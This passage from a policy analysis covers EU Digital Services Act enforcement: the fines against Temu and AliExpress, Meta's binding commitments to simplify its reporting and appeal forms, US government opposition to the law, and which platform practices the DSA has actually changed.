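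Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*, described the penalty against the online marketplace AliExpress as the largest under the DSA so far. The case of Temu, another online marketplace, shows more clearly what happens after a fine. In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to reassess its risks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu has to use reliable metrics, study the limits of its moderation and check whether its recommender systems help illegal goods spread. It has four months to produce an interim assessment.

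The Commission also provisionally found Temu's measures against those risks inadequate. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the Commission's criticisms. The number of human moderators had not grown in line with the number of listings. The software that compared new listings with ones already found to break the rules was not focused enough on unsafe products. When Temu closed a shop for repeated violations, the trader could keep selling through other shops.

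This is close to the oversight Douek wants, since it covers staffing, matching software and penalties together. Doing the same for speech will be harder. An inspector can test whether a toy is dangerous, but people disagree about whether a joke is hateful, and the DSA sets no acceptable error rate for such judgments.

### Meta's binding commitments

Meta has avoided a fine in one case by promising to simplify its forms for reporting illegal content. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made the promises legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

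EU users will be able to reach Meta's form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that users will pick a category, such as fraud, instead of having to give a legal explanation. Meta will also remove prompts that urge people to consult a lawyer before reporting. For appeals, it will add the text box and attachment option that the Commission found missing.

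In 2021, the Board asked Meta to let users explain in an appeal that a post was satire or condemned hate speech. Between August and November 2023, Meta introduced a way for users to add context to their appeals. In February 2024 alone, it received more than 7 million appeals against removals under its hateful conduct rules, and 80 per cent of the users who appealed added context.

The legal route has not been quicker. Meta took a little over two years to act on the Board's advice. The Commission opened its case in April 2024, so nearly three years will have passed if Meta uses the full four months. But with the Commission involved, Meta now risks a fine if it marks the work as complete after doing only part of it.

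Meta said the changes followed "constructive discussions", according to Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram*. Other parts of the investigation continue, including one about tools that let outsiders monitor elections in real time, which grew out of the closure of CrowdTangle. Meta has closed the Board's two recommendations about replacing CrowdTangle, but it has no power to end the Commission's investigation.

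### Opposition from the US government

When Mark Zuckerberg announced the rule changes of January 2025, he said he would work with President Trump against governments that pursued American companies, and he accused Europe of making censorship part of its laws. The US government has since openly opposed the DSA. After X was fined, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on American technology companies and the American people. Later that month, the United States barred entry to Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had championed the law, and to four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. Platformer reported that the government also threatened to refuse visas to foreign workers who had moderated content.

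The two largest DSA fines have gone to Chinese-founded marketplaces, while Meta has so far made binding commitments. Fear of American retaliation might explain the difference, but there are other possible explanations. Unsafe products are easier to prove than unfair moderation, and the Commission also accepted commitments from AliExpress in 2025 before fining it. According to inSüdthüringen, the Commission says its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants improvements more than penalties. The outlet also reported that Meta faced a possible fine over fraud on Facebook and Instagram. Three fines are too few to show whether American pressure has worked.

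Opposition in Washington hasn't protected Meta from other American authorities. TechCentral.ie reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly $16.7 billion to settle a lawsuit in which most US states accused it of designing addictive features for children. That is many times the total of all DSA fines so far.

### Where the law has changed what platforms do

The clearest changes are in what platforms disclose. After Facebook suspended Trump's account in 2021, the Board recommended that it publish figures on account restrictions, broken down by region and country. Meta marked this recommendation as complete in its report on the second half of 2025 because its DSA reports now give such figures for the EU. It closed another recommendation, about government requests, partly by citing the same EU reports and one for Turkey. These reports were written for regulators, and users in India or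 Brazil don't get the same detail.

The law has also changed some products. TikTok withdrew its rewards programme from the EU, and a Dutch court made Meta respect users' choice of a feed that isn't based on profiling. Meta should also introduce new reporting and appeal forms in 2027 if it meets its deadline. A regulator or judge can check all of these changes by opening the app.

Nobody has yet shown that the DSA has made removals more accurate. Testing this would require comparable error rates from before and after the law, which platforms haven't published.

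The right to outside dispute settlement has changed platforms' conduct least, even though it is part of the same law. Platforms have a duty to engage in good faith, but no regulator appears to have fined one for withholding disputed content from reviewers. Platforms, dispute settlement bodies, national regulators and the Commission have been discussing common standards during 2026, including ways to get more content to reviewers.

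The Commission may not need to wait for those standards. Article 35 of the DSA lists carrying out dispute settlement bodies' decisions as one way a large platform can reduce systemic risks. An auditor could therefore ask each platform how many such decisions it received, how many it carried out and why it rejected the others. For the Appeals Centre's hate speech cases, that would mean accounting for about 700 decisions.
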